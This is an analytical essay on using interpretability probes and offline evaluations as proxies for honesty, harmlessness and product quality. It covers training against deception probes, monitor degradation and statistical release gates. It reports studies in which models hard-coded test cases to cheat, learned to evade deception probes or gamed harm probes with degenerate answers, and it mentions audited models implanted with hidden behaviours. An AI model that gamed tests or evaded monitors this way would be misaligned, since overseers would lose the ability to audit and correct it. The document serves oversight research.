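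Suppose a probe's honesty score M is the model's true honesty G plus an independent error N, so that M = G + N. If G and N are normally distributed around zero, the expected honesty of a model with score m is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)).

A model's score is the sum of its honesty, G, and the probe's error, N. If G and N both have a standard deviation of 1 and a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 models, the winner's score will average 3.55, half from honesty and half from error. If the error has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the winner's score will average 2.80, of which 2.24 comes from honesty.

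Selection still helps in this example, since a higher score always means higher expected honesty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which derives the formula, reports a worse pattern from experiments that optimized a language model's answers against a proxy reward model, a network that scores answers. A separate "gold" model represented the true goal. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Normally distributed errors cannot produce this decline, which the paper attributes mainly to the extremal variant.

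El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution, that is, on how common very large errors are. Suppose true honesty again has a standard deviation of 1, and a probe is exact in 999 cases out of 1,000 but scores the remaining case 10 points too high. This probe would look almost perfect in an ordinary accuracy test. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an average true honesty of 1.5. The average rises to 2.3 with 100 candidates but falls to 1.4 with 1,000, because a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and a candidate with an error then scores highest. If the errors fall mainly on dishonest models, searching many candidates can be worse than choosing at random.

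### Choosing a model and changing it

A developer can use a probe to choose among finished models or to change a model while it trains. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 forum post, argues that these two uses have very different effects. In its example, 90% of the available training methods produce a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

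Of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones would pass. A developer who discards every model that fails and tries another method therefore ends up with an aligned model half the time, after an average of 5.6 attempts. The developer could instead penalise failure during training. The post argues that if every misaligned model that fails is only a small change away from one that passes, training will make that change, so the chance of an aligned model will stay at about 10%.

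A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on the test could also change how often models turn out aligned. It applies Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds of alignment before the test.

Without training on the test, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 9 × 1/9 = 1, or a 50% chance. If training on the test made every model pass but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the odds would be 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, or a 60% chance. The developer would be better off even though passing the test no longer gave any information. According to the reply, training runs are also not independent draws, so a developer who has discarded several models should become more pessimistic about the methods that remain.

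Neither post has data on which effect is larger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* offers a partial comparison. It compared reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a high reward, with picking the best of several answers, rather than the best of several models. Reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match the gains from picking, but its gold score rose higher before declining.

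Much also depends on how the probe's score enters the training. Write θ for the model's weights, h for its activations, s(h) for the deception score and λ for the size of the penalty. If the developer adds λ·s(h) to the training loss, the gradient includes

λ × (∂s/∂h) × (∂h/∂θ).

This term favours any change in the activations that lowers the score, whether or not the model's behaviour improves. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a text y is r = r_task − λs, and the usual update follows the average of

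r × ∇ log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the model writes y. Here the score is only a number that makes y more or less likely. No term pushes the model to write the same text with different activations, although the activations may still change as a side effect.

### A coding task that invites cheating

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, trained models by reinforcement learning on a coding task. The models could easily cheat by hard-coding the test cases, that is, by writing a program that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. They learned to do this from the reward for passing tests, whereas earlier studies of evasion had rewarded models directly for harmful output.

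When the researchers added a penalty from a deception probe, the model could stay honest, cheat while its activations changed so that they no longer triggered the probe, or cheat and write text that the probe did not flag. The penalty encouraged evasion only through the text, which agrees with the gradient formula for reinforcement learning.

Training produced honest models when the probe penalty and KL regularization were both strong enough. KL regularization is a second penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. An example shows why a weak probe penalty fails. Suppose cheating always earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.6 on average, and the probe scores honest work at 0. If the probe scores cheating at 0.9, λ must exceed 0.44 for honest work to have the higher average reward after the penalty. If the model finds a way of cheating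 that scores only 0.2, λ must exceed 2. KL regularization makes the model less likely to find such a way of cheating, because it discourages text that the original model would rarely have written.

The runs without any probe penalty matter at least as much for auditing, because they show that a probe can stop detecting deception even when nobody has trained against it. Activations drifted in these runs too, and general deception probes, trained on material other than the coding task, reportedly fell from an AUROC of about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on the coding task reportedly still separated cheating from honest code perfectly.

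Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that deception probes are viable training signals for tasks where models tend to cheat. This is reasonable for hard-coding, because anyone can check the program for cheating. A model that lies about its goals leaves no such evidence, so a developer could not easily tell whether the settings were high enough.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, or false factual claims, in Gemma-3-12B. Their system, built at the interpretability company Goodfire, works in three steps:

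1. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and another flags those that are probably false.
2. The model decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes the change.
3. A further probe scores the retraction or correction. Reinforcement learning uses this score as the reward, multiplied by ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.

The reward comes from probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the text the trained model writes. Changes inside the trained model can therefore affect its reward only by changing that text.

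The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but training accounts for only part of that. Without probes or corrections, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original. Another 13 percentage points came from resolving individual errors. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made its later claims more accurate. Applying the same monitoring and inserted corrections to the original model, without training, reduced hallucinations by roughly 30%.

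The main benefit of using probes was their lower cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search as the judge, compared with about $3,800 with the probes. But in the final test, the monitoring probes caught only 56% of hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those they caught.

The measure of success was only partly independent of the probes. Gemini with web search, rather than the probes, graded the final answers, but Gemini had also supplied the labels for training the probes. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes will tend to learn the same mistake, training will reward the model for making such claims, and the final test will miss them. The researchers reduced this risk by auditing some of the labels by hand. They also checked whether the model had raised its score by making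 fewer claims, and found that it made about as many as before training (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6).

After training, the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary, takes this as evidence that changing the behaviour was far easier than changing the representations. The experiment supports that claim only weakly, because running the probes on the frozen copy removed any reward for changing the representations. It does show that 360 steps of this training did not make the probes worse as a side effect.

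A probe on a frozen copy also loses part of its appeal, because the copy's activations depend only on the text. Two models that write the same sentence get the same score, even if one is lying and the other is sincere. The frozen copy works for hallucinations because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on the model's reasons for making it.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that when this method was used to make models less harmful, longer training turned the answers into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores. The length of the activation vectors in a Llama model stayed within 3% of the original, while a Mistral model became harder to monitor in its last layers. Training directly through the probe changed the activations more, so a low loss could reflect that change instead of better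 behaviour. The study concludes that developers must check the quality of the answers and the reliability of monitoring separately.

### Probes that follow the model

A developer can also keep updating the probe to fit the model's current activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a 2026 study from ETH Zurich and research institutes in Tübingen, compared this with keeping the probe frozen. Both versions backpropagate through the probe, which is the training method that most directly rewards the model for evading it.

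In one experiment, the researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests. At each step the model wrote answers, the probe gave every token a score z, with positive values indicating harm, and training minimised

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL.

A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. The KL term, weighted by β, keeps the model close to the original on ordinary requests. In the updated version, the researchers then ran a fixed set of labelled examples through the changed model and adjusted the probe to the new activations.

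With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero but the answers stayed harmful, averaging above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Harmful and harmless answers were still easy to separate, but the scores of both had fallen, so the fixed threshold no longer worked. With an updated probe, harmfulness fell substantially, and the selected models kept at least 95% of their performance on general tests. A common method of removing safety training raised the harmfulness of the standard Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76, but it raised that of the models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07.

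The study measured the target independently of the probes. The probes learned from an existing set of labelled answers, and a separate language model judged the final answers to other prompts. This is better evidence than Goodfire's, where the same grader supplied the labels and judged the results. But an answer can score as harmless without being a good answer. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The models explicitly refused at most 1% of the time, and a large share of their answers, especially Mistral's, was disrupted text.

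Training for honesty had fewer side effects. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes and tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of them, and its answers stayed coherent. The scores after training are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the training step that scored best on the same 100 prompts they used for the final result. This favoured steps that scored well by chance as well as those where the model was more honest.

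New probes trained after the process worked about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. The dishonesty figure comes from lies the model was instructed to tell. On the pressure prompts, where the honesty gains were measured, a new probe reached only about 0.7, down from 0.73 before training. So training did little damage to monitoring on these prompts, but monitoring was already unreliable there.

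Some researchers worry that constantly refitting the probe will eventually make a property hard for any probe to detect, because the model is pushed to evade every probe that could replace the current one. The experiments lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, so they do not rule this out. When the researchers instead trained a completely new probe after every step, some later layers did become harder to monitor.

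### Toxicity and the unused probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used probes more indirectly. Gemma-3-1B wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The researchers used a probe to pick the least and most toxic of the five, then used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the less toxic reply. For comparison, they also picked replies with an ordinary text classifier.

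They kept some probes out of training and trained new ones afterwards. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

| Replies chosen by | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of unused probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes reduced toxicity by more than a third and remained accurate afterwards. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model needs to keep representing toxicity to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. In another experiment, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's score directly to the loss. Toxicity rose to 35%, only slightly less than the 38% from the same training without the probe. The probe used in that training had an AUROC of 0.942, while new probes reached 0.973, so the model had partly evaded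 the probe it was trained against.

The toxicity rates come from the text classifier, not the probes, but the same classifier labelled the probes' training data, so the measure is again only partly independent. It also favours the version trained on the classifier's own choices, which may explain why that version had the fewest toxic replies. The results come from a single run of a small model, and the difference between 11% and 15% is four replies out of 100.

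### Monitors kept out of training

The first row of the table shows that a probe held back for auditing can become less reliable even if it is never used in training. The text classifier uses no activations, yet after training on its choices, the unused probes had an AUROC of 0.866, and even new probes reached only 0.770.

Preliminary experiments with Qwen3-8B, on a coding task that invites cheating, suggest the same thing. Training against a weak language-model monitor made deception probes worse at separating cheating from honest code. Training against a probe also made several language-model monitors worse, while training against a stronger monitor mostly did not harm the others. In one run against a weak monitor, the AUROC of a strong monitor not used in training fell from 0.996 to 0.810, because honest answers had begun to look suspicious too. These results come from one model and one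 task, with wide margins of error, so they show that such damage can happen but not how often.

A held-out monitor can overestimate an improvement in honesty if it shares errors with the monitor used in training. Suppose the training score is M₁ = G + C + N₁ and the held-out score is M₂ = G + C + N₂, where G is true honesty, C is an error common to both monitors, and N₁ and N₂ are errors specific to each. If all four are independent and normal with mean zero and equal variance, selecting a model with M₁ = 3 gives an expected value of 1 for each of G, C and N₁. The held-out score then averages 2, so the auditor would overestimate the improvement in honesty by a factor of two. The held-out monitor is still useful because it exposes the error specific to M₁, but agreement between the two monitors is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

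A probe and a text monitor can share errors even if they use different inputs, for example because both were trained on labels from the same grader. Training a probe on different data or at a different layer does not guarantee that it will make different errors. The developer has to test the held-out monitor on newly labelled cases from the trained model, including some where the model misbehaved. As after a model update, the developer needs only a new threshold if the monitor's scores have shifted, but a new monitor if it ranks cases less accurately.

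Testing the held-out monitor during training can catch the damage early. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the monitor's results are acceptable is selecting on the monitor and no longer has a held-out check.

### Whether the proxy and the target still move together

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that researchers should stop judging a proxy under optimization pressure by its correlation with the target. Its example is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. When the load on the engine changes, its speed changes too, and the governor opens or closes a valve until the steam supply matches the load again. Supply matches load only because of this feedback loop, and their past correlation would not explain the match.

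Training on a probe is also a feedback loop, in which the probe scores changes to the model and training keeps those that improve the score. According to the talk, this is useful only as long as improvements in the proxy match improvements in the target. Whether they match can change during a run, so a high AUROC on transcripts collected beforehand cannot show that they will match throughout training.

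A developer can look for the change by measuring both quantities at intervals. Suppose that over the first 100 training steps the average deception score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the share of lies in an audited sample falls from 40% to 25%. Over the next 100 steps, the score falls to 0.2, but the share of lies falls only to 24%. The score fell by the same amount in both periods, but lying barely decreased in the second, so training after step 100 mostly improved the score. The same comparison would have revealed the failure in the experiment with frozen probes, where the loss reached zero while the answers stayed harmful.

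The talk proposes a way of thinking about the problem, not a finished method. To predict when the proxy will stop matching the target, researchers would need a causal model of how training changes both the activations and the behaviour, which nobody has for a large language model. Until then, the developer has to keep measuring the target, so the proxy saves less work than it first seemed to.

### The dispute over training on internals

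Critics call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", a phrase that Wehner and Fritz also cite. They want to reserve these tools for auditing. An auditor can still check the activations if training on a model's answers goes wrong, but may have nowhere else to look if the model was trained on the activations themselves. Critics also expect companies to adopt any method that makes a model look better, without first showing that their audits still work, so they think developers should bear the burden of proof.

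Others reply that every training signal is a proxy, including people's ratings of answers, and that probes should be tested empirically like the rest. Ordinary training can also damage probes, as happened in the FAR.AI study's runs without a penalty, so a ban on training against probes would not protect them. Probes might also help where ratings of answers cannot, for example by distinguishing an honest model from one that behaves well only because it recognises a test. People who hold this view generally accept safeguards, such as limiting how far the model can move from the original and keeping some measures out of training.

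The two sides disagree mainly about which is easier for a model to learn, the desired behaviour or a way around the probe. Gemma could often retract a doubtful claim with little difficulty, so honest behaviour was easy to learn. If a task strongly rewards cheating and honest solutions are hard to find, a model is much more likely to learn to evade the probe. The KL term and the frozen copy block some ways of doing this but not others, as the moralizing answers showed.

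The favourable results are strong enough to reject a blanket ban on research, and they support cautious use of the method for properties that someone can check in the text, such as toxicity or false claims. They do not yet support its use for hidden deception, where an independent measure is hardest to obtain. A company that trained on its only good deception probe could see the score fall to zero and be unable to tell whether the model had become honest.

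## A release gate built from past paired measurements

Even a company that never trains on a proxy has to decide when a good proxy score is enough to release a change. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, applies medicine's methods for surrogate endpoints to this decision.

The changes are updates to AI products, such as a new prompt or a different language model. The proxy is an offline evaluation, in which the new version answers a fixed set of sample tasks. Another language model, the judge, usually marks the answers. The audit is an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with users of the old one. Schultzberg's plain-language account, *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (2026), says the evaluation takes hours and the A/B test often takes days or weeks. Spotify Engineering's *Better Experiments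 with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of A/B tests at Spotify lead to a shipped improvement, although about 64% teach the company something useful.

### Why agreement on single answers is not enough

Companies usually validate a judge by checking that it agrees with people about individual answers, but this doesn't show whether a change that raises the judge's score will help users. For example, a new prompt might make a support agent's replies more complete, so that the judge and experts both rate them higher, but also so long that customers stop reading. To predict the effect of the next change, the company needs to know how closely the effects of past changes on the judge's score tracked their effects on users. This is called trial-level association, with each past change treated as a clinical trial.

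Schultzberg proves that individual-level and trial-level association are logically independent by constructing an example of each without the other. In the example with only individual-level association, a change raises users' proxy scores by δ, which is either 1 or 2, and a user's outcome is b times the score plus noise. Within any one change, the new version affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's capture condition holds. But for each value of δ, b is +1/δ in half of the changes and −1/δ in the other half. The effect on the outcome, b × δ, is therefore +1 or −1 with equal probability, so a change that raises the score by 2 is as likely to harm users as one that raises it by 1.

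In the second case, a change moves the score and the outcome by the same amount δ, and each user's score and outcome also contain separate noise. The effect on the score then predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly across changes. But the capture condition fails within a change, because a user's noisy score only partly reflects the effect, so knowing which version the user had still helps predict the outcome.

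### How noise hides a strong relation

Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent, and its numbers are invented. The proxy is the share of sample tickets that the judge marks as correctly resolved. The target is the share of real tickets resolved without a handover to a person or a repeat contact within seven days. The company has logged 200 past changes. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on the proxy and 0.3 points on the target, and the true trial-level R² is 0.6.

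The log contains only estimates of these effects, with a standard error of 1 point for the evaluation and 0.3 points for the A/B test. The noise raises the variance of the proxy effects from 4 to 5 and that of the target effects from 0.09 to 0.18. If the two errors are unrelated, the covariance stays the same, and its square is 0.216. The R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances:

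true effects: 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60

measured effects: 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

A team that correlated its raw numbers would conclude that the evaluation explains only 24% of the variation in results. Subtracting the average noise variance from each measured variance (5 − 1 = 4 and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09) brings the R² back to 0.60. Schultzberg also simulated logs of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. On average, the uncorrected R² was 0.37 too low and the corrected R² was 0.03 too high, although in a single log the corrected R² was typically off by about 0.17.

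The correction fails if the errors are correlated, for example because both numbers come from the same user sessions. In the support example, the estimated R² rose to 0.86 when the correlation between the errors was 0.3, and to 0.98 when it was 0.5.

It can also fail if the company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed an informal check. Suppose both true effects have a variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.5 for each, and only changes with an above-average score entered the log. Dropping the lower half cuts the scores' measured variance from 1.5 to 0.545. Subtracting the noise variance leaves 0.045, and the estimated R² comes out at about 2.4, which is impossible. The standard repair sets it to 1, so a surrogate with a true R² of 0.6 looks perfect. Schultzberg gives a correction for this too, but it requires knowing the rule that selected the changes.

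### The ship, stop or test rule

The gate has to turn a measured gain x on the evaluation into a risk that the change does not help users. If the effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, the expected effect on the target is

m(x) = μ_Y + (Ω_SY / A)(x − μ_S),

where μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the proxy and the target, Ω_SY is their covariance, and A is the variance of the measured gains, including noise. The true effect varies around m(x) with variance

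v = Ω_YY − Ω_SY² / A,

where Ω_YY is the variance of the true effects on the target. In the support example, the averages are 0.5 and 0.05 points, which gives

m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.216.

A change that gains 1 point on the evaluation has an expected effect of 0.097 points on real tickets and a 33% risk of not helping. A change that gains 4 points has an expected effect of 0.375 points and a 4% risk. If the company accepts a 10% risk, m(x) must be at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277, which requires a gain of at least 2.94 points. This minimum gain is the surrogate threshold effect for that level of risk. A change that loses 3.02 points has a 10% chance of helping.

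The company therefore ships a change that gains at least 2.94 points, stops one that loses at least 3.02, and runs an A/B test on everything in between. Without a test, it ships 14% of changes and stops 6%. Of all changes, 43% fail to help, compared with 4.9% of those it ships without a test. The 4.9% is well below 10% because most of these changes exceed the threshold by some margin. A team that keeps revising a change until it barely passes loses that margin.

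| True R² | Gain needed to ship | Shipped | Stopped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an excellent proxy, more than half of the changes still need the audit. Halving the evaluation's standard error helps somewhat, lowering the shipping threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

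These figures assume that the company knows the averages and variances exactly. Schultzberg also simulated gates built from estimates, with a permitted failure rate of 5%. Their average failure rate was well below 5%, but 20% of the gates built from 100 past changes exceeded that limit, as did 6% of those built from 400. The worst gate had a failure rate of 16.8%.

The next change must also resemble the past ones. Suppose an evaluation's scores don't predict outcomes within prompt edits or within model swaps, but swaps usually raise both the score and the outcome while edits lower both. In Schultzberg's version of this example, the R² is 0 within each group and 0.81 when the groups are pooled. A team that knows the kinds of change can avoid relying on the misleading pooled R² by building a separate gate for each kind. In another simulation, one change in five belonged to a hidden group in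 which the score and the outcome were much more weakly related. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true 0.33, but 26% of the shipped changes failed instead of the permitted 10%. This is the most worrying of the simulations for a safety gate, because the problem didn't show up as an error in the R².

### A judge that is harsher on one version

Noise in the evaluation averages out over more tasks, but a biased judge does not. Suppose the old version answers 63% of tasks correctly and the new one 65%, a true gain of 2.0 points. The judge passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so the old version's score is

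0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55%.

If the judge is equally accurate on the new version, that version scores 60.25%. The measured gain is 1.7 points, smaller than the true one but in the right direction. If the judge dislikes the new version's style and passes only 87% of its correct answers, the score is

0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30%,

and a gain of 2.0 points looks like a loss of 0.25.

A bias of three percentage points in one of the judge's error rates is enough to reverse the result, and adding more tasks makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. If a team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, it can conclude that the true effect lies between −3.8 and +3.2. To narrow this range, people have to label answers from both versions so that the team can measure the judge's accuracy on each. Language-model judges are known to favour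 their own outputs, so the problem is most likely when a team swaps one model for another.

A fixed deception probe has the same weakness if fine-tuning makes it miss more lies.

### Failures that nobody sees

Once the gate is in use, the company no longer A/B tests the changes it ships or blocks by score alone, so it doesn't learn whether those decisions were right. Schultzberg proves that the failure rate among shipped changes could be anywhere from 0% to 100% and the data the company still collects would be the same.

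A simulation shows how this could happen. In each period, teams propose 150 changes and the company ships about 19 of them based on the evaluation alone. From the seventh period, teams find changes that raise the judge's score without helping customers. From then on, each point of true gain on the evaluation beyond 2 points lowers the expected outcome by 0.08 points. The failure rate among shipped changes rises to 31%, or about six harmful changes per period. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs, because few of the affected changes end up in those tests.

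The remedy is to audit a random sample of the changes that would otherwise ship without a test. The company can release these changes as usual and keep a small group of users on the old version for comparison, so the audit doesn't delay the release. When the simulated company audited 40% of its shipped changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 periods. This reduced harmful changes shipped after the break from 59 to 23 per run.

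### How many audits it takes

If a share p of approved changes fail and each audit reliably detects a failure, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate among approved changes | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

One failure is weak evidence of a problem if the gate permits a failure rate of 10%. To distinguish a failure rate of 30% from one of 10%, a company could audit 25 changes and raise an alarm at six or more failures. The alarm would go off 3% of the time if the true rate were 10%, and 81% of the time if it were 30%. If the company ships 20 changes per period, auditing 40% of them would produce 25 audits in about three periods, while auditing 5% would take 25 periods.

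Real audits can also be wrong. In the support example, about 16% of the A/B tests on shipped changes would show a negative result, although only 4.9% of those changes truly fail to help. Counting negative results would therefore overstate the failure rate. A better check is to compare the average result with the gate's prediction, which is a gain of 0.38 points for shipped changes. If that average fell by half, 25 audits would again give about an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

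Gates on single requests can require far more audits. In the earlier example of one million requests to Gemini, Google's misuse probe would miss about nine attacks among the roughly 993,000 requests that pass. At that rate, a company would need to examine about 330,000 random passed requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack. Random audits therefore suit gates that fail fairly often, because finding rare failures takes so many audits.

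### The test on Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a news site that tested different headlines for the same article on random groups of readers. Excluding faulty and very small tests left 183 headline changes. The target was the change in the share of readers who clicked. The proxy was the change in how clearly the headline told readers what they would get, as scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model.

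The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise would have reduced the measured R² by only about a third, so it doesn't explain the low value. The gate required a gain of 134 points on a scale with a maximum of 100, so no change passed and every change went to an A/B test.

That is the right behaviour for a gate with a useless proxy, but the test was easy. A headline can attract clicks by withholding the point, so there was little reason to expect clarity to predict clicks. The data also contained ten kinds of headline change, with 9 to 27 examples each, too few to find a relation that holds for only one kind. The paper has no real case in which the gate shipped a change and users then benefited, so the evidence that the gate ships changes safely comes from theory and simulation.

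### Models as stand-ins for people and for other models

Language models can also stand in for the users. In Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, the models' raw predictions recovered only 39% of a treatment's effect on people. Calibrating them on human data closed the gap, but checking that the calibration still holds for a new treatment generally requires measuring people again.

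Researchers who cannot see inside a commercial model often study an open one instead and hope the findings carry over. In the Meta study *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this on eleven models from four families. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded the log-odds of the two answers. They then removed one sentence at a time and measured the change in log-odds, which they call the sentence's attribution. This method needs no access to the model's internals.

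The median R² between two models was 0.718 for predictions but only 0.451 for attributions. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.168. Two models can therefore give the same answer while relying on different parts of the text. The study's conference abstract, also titled *Surrogate Fidelity*, concludes that agreement on predictions is "necessary but insufficient" for findings about one model to apply to another.

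The later version of the study weakens the contrast.

| Questions | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |

Much of the agreement on predictions came from pooling true and false statements, as in the example of prompt edits and model swaps. Competent models give high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones, so their scores correlate strongly across the pooled set even if their confidence varies independently within each group. Within the groups, agreement on predictions was little or no higher than agreement on attributions, and both were modest. A match between two models' answers is therefore still weak evidence that they reached them in the same way.

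Similarity between the models' internals was no better as evidence. The open models' average attention patterns agreed closely (median R² of 0.904), but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions.

Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to predict which sentence of a passage most affected GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where Qwen's own answer depended most strongly on one sentence, its prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for chance. On the other prompts it was right 47% of the time. A researcher could use this difference as a gate, using Qwen's predictions for the first group and testing GPT-4o directly on the rest. Validating a stand-in this way requires the closed model's token probabilities, which the providers of Claude and GPT-5 did not offer.

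### What an interpretability gate would need

The same method could in principle decide whether a newly trained model needs a full interpretability audit. The company would need a log of past changes to its models, recording how much each change shifted the proxy and the audited quantity, with standard errors for both. The changes would have to be of a similar kind, and the company would have to audit them whatever the proxy showed, including versions it later abandoned. Schultzberg's simulations suggest that a few hundred entries would be enough if the statistical model's assumptions hold.

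The closest published datasets each lack some of this. The largest of them is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An investigator program built on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. The researchers also measured how strongly each version showed its behaviour. Someone could run probes on these models and on the original Llama, then compare the changes in probe score with the changes in behaviour. But only four versions share any one behaviour, and every version has an implanted fault, so the dataset has none of the ordinary updates that a release gate would mostly check.

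AuditBench also shows that a tool can pass a quick test without helping in a full audit. Full audits took too long to run during development, so Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether a tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that passed this check did not help the investigator. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features for the format of programming problems in a model that hard-coded test cases, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best tool, which generated many varied text prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Steering the model towards honesty lowered it to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

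*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports paired measurements of interpretability tools instead of model changes. Chanin trained 35 sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features, which made their true quality measurable, and compared that quality with the scores researchers normally use. One score, based on small probes, had a rank correlation of up to 0.87 with true quality. Another had a correlation of about zero at its standard setting, and a third reached −0.64 at one setting, where better autoencoders tended to score worse. Chanin also repeated each test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, which provides the noise estimates that Schultzberg's correction requires.

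Two smaller collections cover changes to models. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports the average shift in activations and the resulting behaviour for 24 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. Six groups of traits appeared in the behaviour, but only empathy also appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares a model with 30 versions trained to play different characters. Fine-tuning lowered the average score by 0.35 on the original probe and by 0.29 on probes refitted to each version. The two results roughly agree, but both come from proxies, so comparing them cannot show whether either tracks what the model believes.

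A company that built the missing dataset might wait a long time before it saved any audits overall. If the gate decided 20% of changes, as in the support example, it would take about 1,000 further changes to save the 200 full audits used to build the dataset. With random audits of 40% of the shipped changes, it would take about 1,400. A product team gets its log from A/B tests it runs anyway, but an AI company would have to run most of the interpretability audits just to build the dataset.
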